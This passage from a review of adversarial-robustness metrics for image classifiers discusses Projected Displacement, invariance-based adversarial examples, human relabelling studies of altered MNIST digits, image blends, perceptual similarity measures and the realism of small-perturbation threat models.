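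These accuracies are probably too high, because AutoAttack did not account for the new limit in its search. Muthukumar and colleagues note that an adapted attack would often give a lower and more accurate figure. XCiT-L12 rises from last place to fifth, but an attack designed for the combined limit might reverse that. The test also does not show how the models would do at a threshold of 1, where, by the theorem, a perfect classifier makes no errors.

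### Perturbations with a score of zero

Projected Displacement can miss a harmful perturbation. In the four-pixel example, darkening all four pixels by 0.11 fools the classifier, but the Projected Displacement is zero because the change moves the "left" image no closer to any of the three "right" images along the lines that join them.

On ImageNet, with 50 representatives from each of 1,000 classes, the measure uses 49,950 directions for every image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at least 100,578 independent directions are at right angles to all 49,950. A perturbation in any combination of these remaining directions scores zero, and only the range of valid pixel values limits its length. Muthukumar and colleagues kept the ℓ∞ threshold in their attack, which keeps such perturbations from becoming very large.

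The score helps judge whether a classifier's mistake was reasonable. A score near zero means the image has hardly moved toward another class, so the classifier had no good reason to change its answer. But the score is a poor unit for ranking classifiers by the perturbations they withstand, because an attack can keep it close to zero while the perturbation grows. Muthukumar and colleagues don't expect the score to rank two class-preserving changes by how different they look, and adversarial perturbations preserve the class by definition.

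Some perturbations that alter the true class also have low scores. Any change shorter than half the distance to the nearest representative of another class scores below 1. Shi and Ding's hand-made change to the digit 1 is about 2.3 long, so it would count as safe if that representative were more than 4.6 away. Risse and colleagues found that MNIST digits lie 3.03 to 10.18 from their nearest neighbours of another class. With only 50 representatives per class, the nearest one will often be farther away than the nearest digit in the full data set.

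Another weakness is that each direction is a straight line between two lists of pixel values. An image halfway along such a line is a faint overlay of two photographs, and its true class is unclear. Natural changes to an image, such as turning an object or redrawing part of it, rarely follow these lines. On the lionfish photograph, a change of perspective scores 0.80, about a quarter of the score for a change to another class. DreamSim gives the same change of perspective only 0.03, about 5% of its score for a change to another class.

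### Comparing scores between data sets

Like the interpolation ratio, Projected Displacement does not depend on the unit of the pixel values or on a brightness shift common to all images. It also accounts for the spacing between classes, because it uses a separate distance for each direction.

However, the score depends on β and on the choice of representatives. Changing β from 1/2 to 1 halves every score. On the lionfish photograph, this would reduce the number of corruptions scoring above 1 from eight to two, while the change to another class would still score 1.65. Two runs on the same data can give different scores because the selection of representatives starts with a random image.

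Adding representatives can raise a score but never lower it, because the measure takes the maximum over all of them. With k = 50, an ImageNet image has 49,950 representatives of other classes, but a CIFAR-10 image would have only 450, so a perturbation of it has far fewer directions to match. Even with the same k and β, equal scores on the two data sets may not represent the same fraction of the distance to a real change of class.

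## What these measures miss

Almost all the measures so far start from the smallest change that alters a classifier's prediction. A classifier can also fail by keeping its prediction after the true class has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call an altered input that causes this failure an invariance-based adversarial example.

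In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same answer looks perfectly robust. Its poor accuracy reveals the problem, but milder cases are harder to detect. In the four-pixel task, the ideal classifier subtracts the right column from the left and answers "left" when the result is positive. A biased classifier that adds 0.3 to the result before checking its sign still labels the "left" image and the "right" images A and B correctly.

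| Measure for the "left" image, toward A | Ideal classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal ℓ2 perturbation | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Share of the distance to A | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Point on the line where the prediction changes (α) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Size relative to the interpolation baseline | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The biased classifier scores at least as high on every measure. But if we darken both left pixels and brighten both right pixels by 0.175, the right column becomes brighter, at 0.85 against 0.75, and the biased classifier still answers "left". This error would show up on image C, whose right column is only 0.1 brighter, but not in a data set without such close cases.

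Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguishes points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It ignores ten of the coordinates and still labels nearly all test points correctly. If we increase the ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until it reaches the outer one, the classifier's answer stays the same. By our calculation, this takes a change of length 0.70 for a typical point. Ordinary adversarial perturbations that keep a point on its own sphere fool the classifier only on the outer sphere, so a test limited to them would find no fault on the inner one.

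Classifiers that first round every pixel to 0 or 1 have a similar problem. This rounding would protect the rounded digits of Ding and colleagues, but Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that look clearly different to a person and become identical after rounding.

### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the distance from an input x with true class y to a real change of class as

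ε\*(x) = smallest ‖δ‖ such that x + δ has a true class other than y

Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns an image x into an image of another class, not counting images that no person could label. A classifier that is robust at x for a threshold above ε\*(x) must misclassify some image of another class. If the threshold is below ε\*(x), the classifier may still misclassify images after larger changes that do not alter the class. No threshold prevents both errors when some of these harmless changes are larger than ε\*(x).

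A distance measure would avoid this conflict if it always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier using such a measure would make no errors, even with one labelled example of each class, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

Researchers altered MNIST digits to test existing classifiers. For each test digit, they rotated and shifted the training digits of other classes, chose the closest result, and made the test digit more like it, keeping the change within a threshold. Another version, for the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed pixels, copied over only some groups of pixels. Its successful changes affected 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

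Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Allowed change | Success of automated changes | Success of changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ norm, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0 norm | 55% | not listed |

People all gave the same label to 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The next table shows how often four classifiers agreed with people on the successful automated changes. All four had labelled 99% of the unmodified digits correctly. ABS and Binary-ABS are two related defences.

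| Classifier | ℓ0 norm | ℓ∞ norm, 0.3 | ℓ∞ norm, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 (ℓ∞) | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every defence did worse than the undefended network in all three columns, although the figures for 0.3 are imprecise because a success rate of 21% leaves only about 21 images. At a threshold of 0.4, Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% but agreed with people on only 8% of these images.

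Even a mathematical guarantee does not prevent a model from keeping the original label when people think the image has changed class. One defence is proven to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, including the unsuccessful ones, the defence gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the examples made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label stays correct under every allowed change, and people often disagreed.

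Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of length 22. Random changes of the same lengths are imperceptible. A classifier should change its answer for the pineapple but not for the random change, so no ℓ2 threshold can separate the two. These two examples are hand-picked, but the same can happen wherever the object is small, because a short change is enough to cover it.

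### The nearest recorded input and the nearest possible one

The relabelled digits also show how far an inter-class distance can be from ε\*(x). For roughly a quarter of the digits, people saw another digit after an ℓ∞ change of at most 0.3. A threshold of 0.3 had looked attainable on MNIST because it is less than half of 0.737, the smallest recorded ℓ∞ distance between classes.

Dividing by the recorded distance therefore makes perturbations look too small. A perturbation of 0.1 is 14% of the recorded distance of 0.737, but for those digits it is at least a third of the distance to a real change of class. Limits computed from conflicting pairs have the same weakness, because they include only conflicts between recorded inputs.

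Tramèr and colleagues attribute the gap to how researchers prepare data sets. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an unlimited supply of them might not include the altered images. Preparation can also make an irrelevant feature predictive. The number of bright pixels is generally a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and ℓ∞ changes of 0.4 do not remove it.

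A simple model shows how the distance between inputs in a data set can overstate the distance to a real change of class. The true class is the sign of one feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class in almost all of the data set, but is almost unrelated to it elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on the data set and withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.99, but a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature alters the true class. Inputs of different classes in the data set nearly always differ by 2 in the second feature, so even half the distance between them is at least 1, about twice the distance to a real change of class.

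Searching among rotated and shifted copies of the recorded inputs, as Tramèr and colleagues did, could reduce the overestimate. If these edits preserve the class, the resulting distance is still an upper bound on ε\*(x) and is at least as tight as the ordinary inter-class distance. Tramèr and colleagues did not use this distance as a baseline, and their search took minutes per digit.

Rotations and shifts can also improve training. Networks trained to withstand small rotations, shifts and ℓ∞ changes together agreed with people more often on the altered digits. But when the training threshold was large, they still did worse than an undefended network.

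### What people see in a blend

A blend of two photographs is a double exposure and may not have a true class. The four-pixel task avoids this problem because one column of a blend is nearly always brighter than the other. For photographs, we need to know what people see in the blend.

Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, studied blends of CIFAR-10 images, which some training methods use as additional data. They told 81 people which two classes were in each of 2,070 blends and asked them to estimate the proportions. The median estimates followed an S-shaped curve. On average, people judged even blends correctly, but their estimates changed more steeply than the true proportions around the middle. Their average confidence fell from 0.79 when one image made up 90% of the blend to 0.72 at 75% and 0.63 for an even blend.

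People's judgements vary widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. People judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car. In a separate task, 70 people chose the blend they thought others would see as an even mixture. For 101 of 249 pairs, the choice was at least 15 percentage points away from even in at least one version of the task. Projected Displacement places the change of class halfway between two images, which agrees with the average judgement but not with the judgements of many of these pairs.

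Collins and colleagues also let eight people spread probability over all ten CIFAR-10 classes when judging blended images. The participants sometimes assigned probability to a class that was in neither of the two original images. However, the sample was small, and CIFAR-10 images are blurry even before blending.

In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) used larger ImageNet photographs and did not tell people what the blends contained. They showed 300 people evenly mixed blends, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to write down what they saw.

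| What was recognised | People | VGG-19 network |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two images | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| Both | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| Neither | 23.2% | 6.0% |

The network's figures use a generous rule that counts an image as recognised if one of its five most likely classes is also among the five most likely for the blend. With only the top two classes, the network recognised neither image in 21.4% of blends.

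An image's gradient, which measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, was the best single predictor of which image people would report. It predicted their choice 74% of the time. A blend of a sharply detailed dog and a smooth aeroplane may therefore still look like a dog when the aeroplane makes up well over half of it. Showing the blends only briefly probably also increased the share in which people recognised nothing.

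No single value of α is correct for every pair of photographs. Halfway along the line between two images, people may still see the first, may already see the second, or may see neither. A classifier that labels both images correctly has to switch somewhere between them, and where people see no clear class, we can't call any particular switching point an error. The interpolation baseline therefore does not measure the distance to a real change of class. A change of prediction near one end of the line is better evidence of a fault than one near the middle.

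### Norms and human judgement

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that norms don't reliably measure visual similarity, because a change can have a small norm but look large, or the reverse.

Similar images can be far apart by these measures. Researchers slightly rotated or shifted two CIFAR-10 photographs to fool a network, and the edits changed at least 3,010 of each image's 3,072 values, with ℓ2 lengths of at least 15.83 and ℓ∞ sizes of at least 0.87. CIFAR-10 images of different classes can be as little as 3.61 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so a slight rotation or shift can change an image more, by that measure, than replacing it with a picture of a different object.

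To test the reverse, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people and divided them into groups that labelled either unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, or images altered to fool people as well. The two kinds of alteration were the same or nearly the same size in the chosen norm. The table gives the share of labels that matched the original class.

| Data set and size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
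|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, just under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 length 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ size 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People were confident about the altered digits (4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5), so most of these probably did become different digits. Confidence was lower for the altered photographs, at about 3. Many people may not have recognised any object in them, which would be weaker evidence that the class had changed.

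The ℓ∞ result still matters for choosing thresholds. A threshold of 0.1 looks attainable on CIFAR-10 because it is just under half the smallest distance between classes in the training data. However, it allows changes after which people give the original label only about a third of the time. Ordinary attacks do not usually produce such images, and Sharif and colleagues say they are not calling earlier adversarial examples perceptible. But a robust classifier has to handle every change within the threshold.

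They also examined structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. SSIM was only 0.36 for one of the two rotated or shifted photographs. It was 0.95 for a portrait and a copy with a different person's face, but 0.87 for the same portrait and a copy with added noise. They recommend having people judge similarity as well as measuring it with formulas.

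### Harmless edits as a baseline

Another way to judge a perturbation is to compare it with an edit that everyone accepts as harmless. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) does this for an attack on systems that answer questions about images. The attack could change pixels by up to 8/255. The paper compares the attacked images with copies saved as JPEGs at quality 95, and with copies cropped by two pixels and then resized to the original dimensions.

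The changes were measured with SSIM and LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares a trained network's internal responses to two images. A lower LPIPS value means greater similarity.

| Change | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, up to 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| JPEG copy | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Two-pixel crop | 0.074 | 0.696 |

They call the perturbation small but not strictly invisible, because a minority of images looked different on close inspection. The highest LPIPS value for a single image was 0.385, about five times the average for the crop.

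The paper does not use the edits as units for measuring the attack, but its figures can be used to do so. In LPIPS, the attack is 11 times as large as the JPEG edit and 0.9 times as large as the crop. With 1 − SSIM as the distance, it is 3.3 times as large as the JPEG edit and 0.36 times as large as the crop. The relative size of the same perturbation therefore ranges from 0.36 to 11, depending on the edit and the similarity measure.

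A comparison between data sets would have to fix both choices and adapt the edit to the image size, since a two-pixel crop removes 6% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1% of a 224-pixel one. An edit that is harmless to people may still cause a classifier to make a mistake, as the rotated photographs show. The baseline describes how noticeable a perturbation is, not how close the image is to another class.

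Learned similarity measures built on deep networks also inherit those networks' sensitivity to adversarial perturbations, as *R-LPIPS* (2023) points out. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines whether imperceptible changes can overturn LPIPS judgements. For DreamSim, the network fine-tuned on human judgements, *LipSim* (2023) reports that an attack on 500 ImageNet images raised the average distance between each original and its altered copy from 0 to 0.6, although the two looked the same. In the experiments of Muthukumar and colleagues, replacing an image with a photograph of another class produced an average distance of only about 0.5.

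An attack on a classifier does not normally target the similarity measure, so the LPIPS figures above may well be fair. LPIPS is more likely to mislead when it sets the limit on the perturbation, because the attack then searches for images that stay within that limit. Training against attacks with LPIPS limits has nevertheless been useful. According to *R-LPIPS*, networks trained this way also resisted kinds of attack not used in training.

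### Text and categorical records

We cannot average two texts, or two records with categories such as occupation and region, but we can count their differences. The distance between two records can be the number of fields that differ, and the distance between two texts can be the number of words to insert, delete or replace. The table follows from the definitions of the measures and is not taken from any source covered here.

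| Measure | What it requires | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal perturbation and robustness curve | A distance | Yes, in whole numbers of edits |
| Inter-class distance | A distance | Yes |
| Lowest robust error from conflicting pairs | A check whether two inputs can reach the same valid input | Yes |
| Interpolation baseline | A straight line | Only if we choose an order of edits |
| Root-mean-square size, tilt and Projected Displacement | Numerical features | Not directly |

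The limit at half the inter-class distance assumes that a valid input lies midway between two inputs from different classes. If two records differ in four fields, changing two of those fields in one record to match the other gives a midpoint, but the resulting combination may be impossible, such as a newborn with a driving licence. A classifier might then withstand perturbations larger than half the distance without making an error.

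Suppose two loan applications differ in occupation, housing and region. A classifier approves the first, but refuses it once both occupation and housing match the second. If interpolation changes the region last, the prediction changes after two edits. In the other four of the six possible orders, it changes after three. If switching the occupation to some third value is enough for a refusal, the minimal perturbation is one edit, and its relative size is 1/2 or 1/3 depending on the order. The relative size cannot exceed 1 if all the intermediate records are valid. Averaging the baseline over all orders would remove the arbitrary choice of order.

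Counting edits doesn't measure how much each edit changes the meaning. Inserting "not" into a review can reverse its meaning, while replacing "film" with "movie" barely changes it, yet each counts as one edit. Representing words as lists of numbers makes it possible to average them, but the average of two words usually doesn't correspond to any word.

Text has one advantage over photographs, because people can change a document's meaning with a few edits more easily than they can repaint a photograph within a pixel threshold. Tramèr and colleagues mention a project in which people changed the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible. The number of edits is an upper bound on the distance to a real change of class, and it does not depend on which other documents are in the data.

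### Attackers who need not keep changes small

All these measures assume that the size of a change matters to someone. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues question this assumption in security settings. They argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in a security context should give at least one realistic example in which those rules would apply, preferably with an existing system and an attacker who plausibly has a motive.

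Attackers often don't need to keep pixel changes small. Someone who wants to get a banned image past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose another image. Sharif and colleagues mention attacks with images that mean nothing to people but that a network reads as street signs. They also describe a traveller who disguises their face at an airport, where the disguise can change many pixels as long as the guards don't find it suspicious. Cost or suspicion limits such attackers, and neither a norm nor a relative size measures these limits.

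Small perturbations can still reveal errors. Gilmer and colleagues write that errors found by such attacks are "still just errors and are worth removing if possible" (quoted in Boing Boing's *hot dog or not*, 2019). They propose presenting this research as a contribution to machine learning in general and studying realistic attackers separately. Jacobsen and colleagues, despite their criticism, also call robustness to norm-limited changes a useful benchmark task.

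Small changes are practical to study because nobody has to label the result again. If a change is certain to be too small to alter an input's true class, and the model classified the original correctly, any different prediction is an error. A program can count millions of these errors, whereas large or unrestricted changes require people to judge each image. This argument for small changes is stronger for cautious thresholds, such as 0.1 on MNIST, than for 0.3 or 0.4, where people sometimes see a different digit.

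Cautious thresholds keep the test valid, but the test still doesn't measure how well a classifier detects real changes of class. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes smaller than 0.1 missed more of these than an undefended network did. A classifier can therefore improve on the small-change test while getting worse at detecting that a 3 has been changed into a 5.
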